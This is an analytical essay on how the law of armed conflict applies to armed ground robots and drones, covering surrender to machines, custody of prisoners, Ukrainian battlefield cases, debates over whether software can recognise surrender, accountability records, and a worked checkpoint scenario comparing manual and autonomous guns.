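In a battle, the operator rarely needs to justify firing as defence of the robot. An enemy soldier who is trying to blow it up is a lawful target anyway. A civilian who sabotages it to help the enemy is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, and the operator may fire while that lasts if the other rules allow it. A thief who wants its batteries or a child throwing stones is not taking a direct part.

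Where policing rules apply, an operator may not kill somebody merely to save a robot, because the robot is property. That may change if losing the robot would endanger people, for example if somebody is about to pull a loaded machine gun off it and turn it on a crowd. Even then, locking the gun remotely or driving the robot away would be better if either could still work.

US self-defence rules leave unclear whether an operator may use force to protect an unmanned machine. *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (Lin, 2016) quotes the standing order, which gives commanders a right and obligation to defend their units and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Lin asks whether a drone operator could attack a radar that had locked on to the empty aircraft, but doesn't answer. If "unit" includes its equipment, an operator might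 read the order as permission to shoot somebody tampering with a robot. A commander can prevent this by listing which robots, if any, are dangerous enough in the wrong hands to justify lethal force, and telling operators to give up the rest.

### How a soldier surrenders to a machine

An operator must not fire at anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, unless that person then commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Killing a person who has surrendered is a war crime. Commanders may not order that there be no survivors.

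There is no complete list of surrender signals. Soldiers on land normally lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or at least raise their hands (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023, *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*). A tank crew may point the main gun away and climb out. A white flag traditionally means somebody wants to talk, and not every army treats it as surrender.

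*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach military law, describes Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to aerial drones. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline called "I Want to Live" and receives a meeting place. When a drone arrives, the soldier faces it and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the signal, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the hotline has arranged more than 4,000 surrenders with drones as guides.

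Lawyers disagree about when a surrender to a drone takes effect. The US manual requires that the other side be able to accept it. During the Iraq war, an American helicopter crew killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after a lawyer advised the crew that nobody could surrender to an aircraft. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte reject that view, arguing that an operator who can see a soldier's raised hands, acknowledge them and guide the soldier away has roughly as much control as a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners. The drone doesn't need a weapon, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

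Jasutis and colleagues go further. They argue that the protocol does not make protection depend on whether accepting a surrender is feasible, so a soldier is protected once he or she has clearly given up, even if the battle continues nearby. Their rule is the safer one for a ground robot's crew to follow. The robot can usually stay where it is, so its operator has little excuse for treating a surrender as impossible to accept.

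A robot can also reduce the danger of a false surrender. In Iraq in 2003, US Marines died in at least two ambushes by Iraqis who pretended to surrender, and American soldiers then became much more willing to shoot anyone who surrendered in the wrong way. If a robot goes forward first, an ambush may destroy only the robot.

Jasutis and colleagues describe a hard case in which 40 soldiers have laid down their weapons and are walking towards a trench. At 50 metres, 20 of them start to run. They could be attacking or fleeing fire from their own side, and it matters whether anybody told them to walk. Jasutis and colleagues conclude that the defenders may shoot the runners. Troops in the trench might have ten seconds to decide. An operator whose robot is well in front of the trench could order all 40 soldiers to lie down and see who obeys.

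### Who takes custody

Captors have to protect, feed and clothe prisoners and treat their wounds. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how an army would do this through a drone, and how it would stop other units from shooting prisoners who are still walking towards its lines. A ground robot can do some of this by bringing water and bandages or carrying someone who can't walk. In January 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* reported, based on information from DevDroid, that Ukrainian special forces had used an armed DevDroid robot to take a prisoner from the front to other troops.

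Moving a prisoner by robot may be dangerous. One Ukrainian officer said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, according to the Lowy Institute. Captors must not expose prisoners to danger unnecessarily while they wait for evacuation, so in those conditions it may be better to leave a prisoner in shelter until dark.

The robots now in use can't properly search or restrain a prisoner. Soldiers have to do that at the handover, where a hidden grenade could still kill them. If no one can collect or escort the prisoners, Jasutis and colleagues say the captors must let them go unharmed, even though they may fight again. A commander who sends a robot far beyond the nearest infantry should first plan a route for prisoners.

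### Three prisoners near Lyman

On 27 January 2026, DevDroid released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes the soldiers walking up to the robot one at a time after an assault that used only unmanned systems. They took off their gear and lay down beside it, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026).

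Euromaidan Press calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes it as remotely operated. He says the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade carried out the operation near Lyman. This difference matters because a person at the controls could recognise the surrender and hold fire, so the video is not evidence that software can. The operator may also have had a second view, since Futurism's *Sir Render* reports that a separate drone appeared to be watching the soldiers.

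The Lowy Institute says this was probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. The same brigade had made a similar claim the previous July. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that an aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blasted the entrance to a dugout in Kharkiv region, and that the Russians inside gave up with no Ukrainian infantry present. Which surrender counts as the first depends on whether robots that carry only explosives are included.

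Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to unmanned systems of all kinds that winter. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports that in several cases operators kept the soldiers in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until ground forces took custody. Operators have a practical as well as a legal reason to accept surrenders, because Ukraine wants prisoners to exchange for its own.

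These cases show that surrender to a remotely operated robot can work, but not how often it fails. DevDroid has little reason to publish a video in which somebody raised their hands and the operator fired anyway. The law generally doesn't require attackers to give their targets a chance to surrender. The five Russians whom robots killed north of Dobropillya had no such chance, because they reportedly never heard the robots coming.

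### Could software recognise a surrender?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, doubted that software would be able to recognise surrender reliably for some time, perhaps several decades. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) argues that finding a soldier in a picture is much easier than working out what the soldier is doing. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so the software has to recognise the intention to surrender.

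Sparrow divides the intention to surrender into three parts: the soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, to communicate this, and to make the message so plain that ignoring it would be unreasonable. The software would also have to recognize a fake surrender. If it accepted every raised hand, enemy soldiers could stop an attack by raising their hands and resume fighting when the robot left.

How reliable the software has to be depends on the moral standard it is held to. Sparrow considers three: matching soldiers as they actually behave, matching soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. Even a weapon that recognised 95% of surrenders would have about a 14% chance of attacking at least one of three soldiers who surrendered one at a time, as those near Lyman did, assuming each mistake were independent.

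Sparrow examines several ways around the problem:

- A person could approve every attack, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous and couldn't fire without a link.
- The weapon could attack only people who are shooting, but soldiers would learn to stop when it came near.
- Soldiers could carry electronic surrender beacons, but irregular fighters probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier with a broken beacon couldn't surrender.
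- An army could use such weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as against submarines.

Sparrow prefers restricting where armies use armed robots. This would rule out much of what a ground robot might do, because he considers infantry in towns and jungle among the hardest cases.

He also distinguishes between weapons on a tight and a long leash. A weapon is on a tight leash if it strikes moments after an operator checks the target, so the operator can take responsibility for noticing a surrender. A sentry gun that chooses its own targets all night is on a long leash, because nobody checks whether a person has surrendered before it fires. A robot that drives into a chosen shelter and explodes may also be on a longer leash than its crew realise. If it takes 48 minutes to arrive and nobody watches the last part of the journey, the people inside could come out with their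 hands up without being seen.

Sparrow's point about perception is weaker than it was in 2015, because cameras and image software have improved greatly and estimating a person's posture from clear video is now routine. Judging whether a surrender is genuine remains difficult for people too. A buyer should ask for tests in daylight, at night and in smoke, in which soldiers surrender with an injured arm, a rifle still on its sling, or only a piece of cloth to wave.

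### Would a machine without fear show more restraint?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a robot could follow the law of armed conflict when deciding whether to fire. Because it has no life to protect, it can wait in situations where a frightened soldier may shoot first. Arkin would judge autonomous weapons by whether they behave at least as well as real soldiers. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compares them with human soldiers, who misidentify people too.

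There is good evidence that fear affects soldiers' decisions to fire. Soldiers at Iraqi checkpoints killed hundreds of civilians, often mistaking them for bombers, and false surrenders made American troops quicker to fire. But remote control also removes the operator from danger, so an army can get much of the benefit of reducing fear without letting software choose targets.

Sparrow objects that software may follow its rules and still misinterpret a scene. There is little direct evidence either way, because no army has published a comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons facing the same mix of fighters, civilians and people surrendering. Software for finding landmines did much worse on unfamiliar ground, which is a reason to test a weapon in the kind of place where it will be used. Schmitt replied to critics in 2013 that no country was planning weapons that would hunt people without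 limits on area or type of target. Such limits mean the software has fewer situations to handle, but they don't help it recognise a farmer who walks into the permitted area.

Others object that distance makes killing easier. *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) cites reports that Russian forces in Kherson have used small camera-guided drones in a systematic effort to terrorise civilians. The pilots were far from their victims and could see them through the drones' cameras. The attacks show that the operator's safety doesn't guarantee restraint, but they don't prove that distance was the cause. Soldiers have also massacred civilians at close range, and orders may matter more than distance.

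Kherson also poses a problem for Arkin's argument. A machine would not attack out of hatred, but it would hunt civilians if a commander set it to, whereas a human pilot might refuse. Whether it attacked civilians would depend on who chose its targets and whether anyone could check that choice.

### Who answers for a wrongful shot

A third objection to autonomous weapons is that responsibility is spread among so many people that nobody answers for a death. Schmitt cites the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which says that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Investigators would therefore have somebody to question, but that person's supervisory role doesn't establish that they did anything wrong.

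An operator who deliberately shoots a civilian commits a war crime. An honest and reasonable mistake normally isn't one, although carelessness may still lead to military punishment. Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give, and for crimes by their troops if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation, even if no individual is guilty.

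Victims will usually find it hardest to hold the maker responsible. Since 1988, US courts have protected contractors that followed precise government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. A buyer's contract should therefore require the maker to report and correct faults.

| What went wrong | Who may answer, besides the state | Records an investigator needs |
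|---|---|---|
| The operator recognised a civilian and fired | The operator, and a commander who ordered or tolerated it | The picture on the operator's screen, and recorded speech |
| Orders allowed fire at any car past a line | The commander | The rules of engagement and orders for that day |
| The gun fired late and hit a passer-by | The maker, or officials who accepted a known fault | The times when the operator sent the command, the robot received it and the gun fired |
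| Software marked a civilian as a fighter | The operator, or commanders and officials who ignored poor test results | The software version, its settings, what it displayed and earlier test results |

An investigator needs both the robot's own recording and the video the operator saw. The recording may clearly show a child who was only a grey smear on the operator's screen because the link had compressed the picture. An investigator who saw only the recording might blame an operator who could not have seen the child. Without the recording for comparison, the army might never learn that a better link would have prevented the death.

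The control station should keep a copy of the video and commands, because an explosion may destroy the robot. Somebody outside the unit should hold another copy, so that those under investigation can't alter the only record. The record also has to include attacks that an operator called off, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a unit often holds fire when in doubt.

However good a robot's recorder is, its records are useful only if somebody has the authority and staff to examine them. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian harm fell from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not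 investigate major incidents, such as the US attack on an Iranian school in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

### One car, three operators

Suppose an army is policing a town and has put an armed robot beside a road block. The nearest soldiers are 300 metres behind it, at a second, stronger barrier, and nobody else is close. A car approaches at 50 km/h. The operator sees it at 200 metres and switches on a light and a recorded warning.

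An alert driver would start to brake about 130 metres from the first barrier. This driver doesn't, and the car will reach the barrier in 9.5 seconds. The operator can see two people in the front seats but not their faces or hands.

**The first operator** controls the gun manually, and it locks if the link fails. Her only evidence of a bomb is that the car hasn't slowed. If the car is carrying one, the blast at the first barrier would destroy the robot but probably kill only the people in the car. She repeats the warning and holds fire.

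The second operator has software that tracks vehicles and keeps the gun on whichever one he selects. It draws a red box labeled "threat" around the car. The software has reacted only to the car's speed and position, which he already knew, though he might mistake the box for a second opinion. The law requires the same answer from him as from the first operator. If he selects the car and fires, he can't defend himself simply by pointing to the box, and an investigator should ask what his commander had told him about how often the label was wrong.

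The third operator supervises a gun that selects its own targets. Her commander has set it to fire at any car still travelling faster than 40 km/h when it is 60 metres from the barrier. The gun will fire in just over five seconds unless she stops it. If noticing the danger, pressing the button and the link delay take a total of 2.9 seconds, as in the earlier checkpoint example, she has a little over two seconds to think. If she is watching another screen or the link fails, the gun will fire without her input.

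The commander's setting is also wrong for this road. A driver who looks up 50 metres from the barrier, takes two seconds to react and then brakes firmly would stop about three metres short of it, but the gun would already have fired. The commander has in effect decided in advance to shoot inattentive drivers when no one else's life is in immediate danger, a decision that would be very hard to justify under policing rules. He should answer for it even if the operator had time to press the button.

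Now suppose 20 people are queuing at the first barrier, and the car accelerates after the second warning and swerves towards them. The first two operators have much better evidence of an attack and may have no other way to protect the queue. Either could lawfully fire, even if the driver later turns out to have had a seizure. The third operator's gun would also fire, but for the same reason as before. The commander's setting takes no account of the people in the queue, so the gun would fire even if they were standing directly behind the car.
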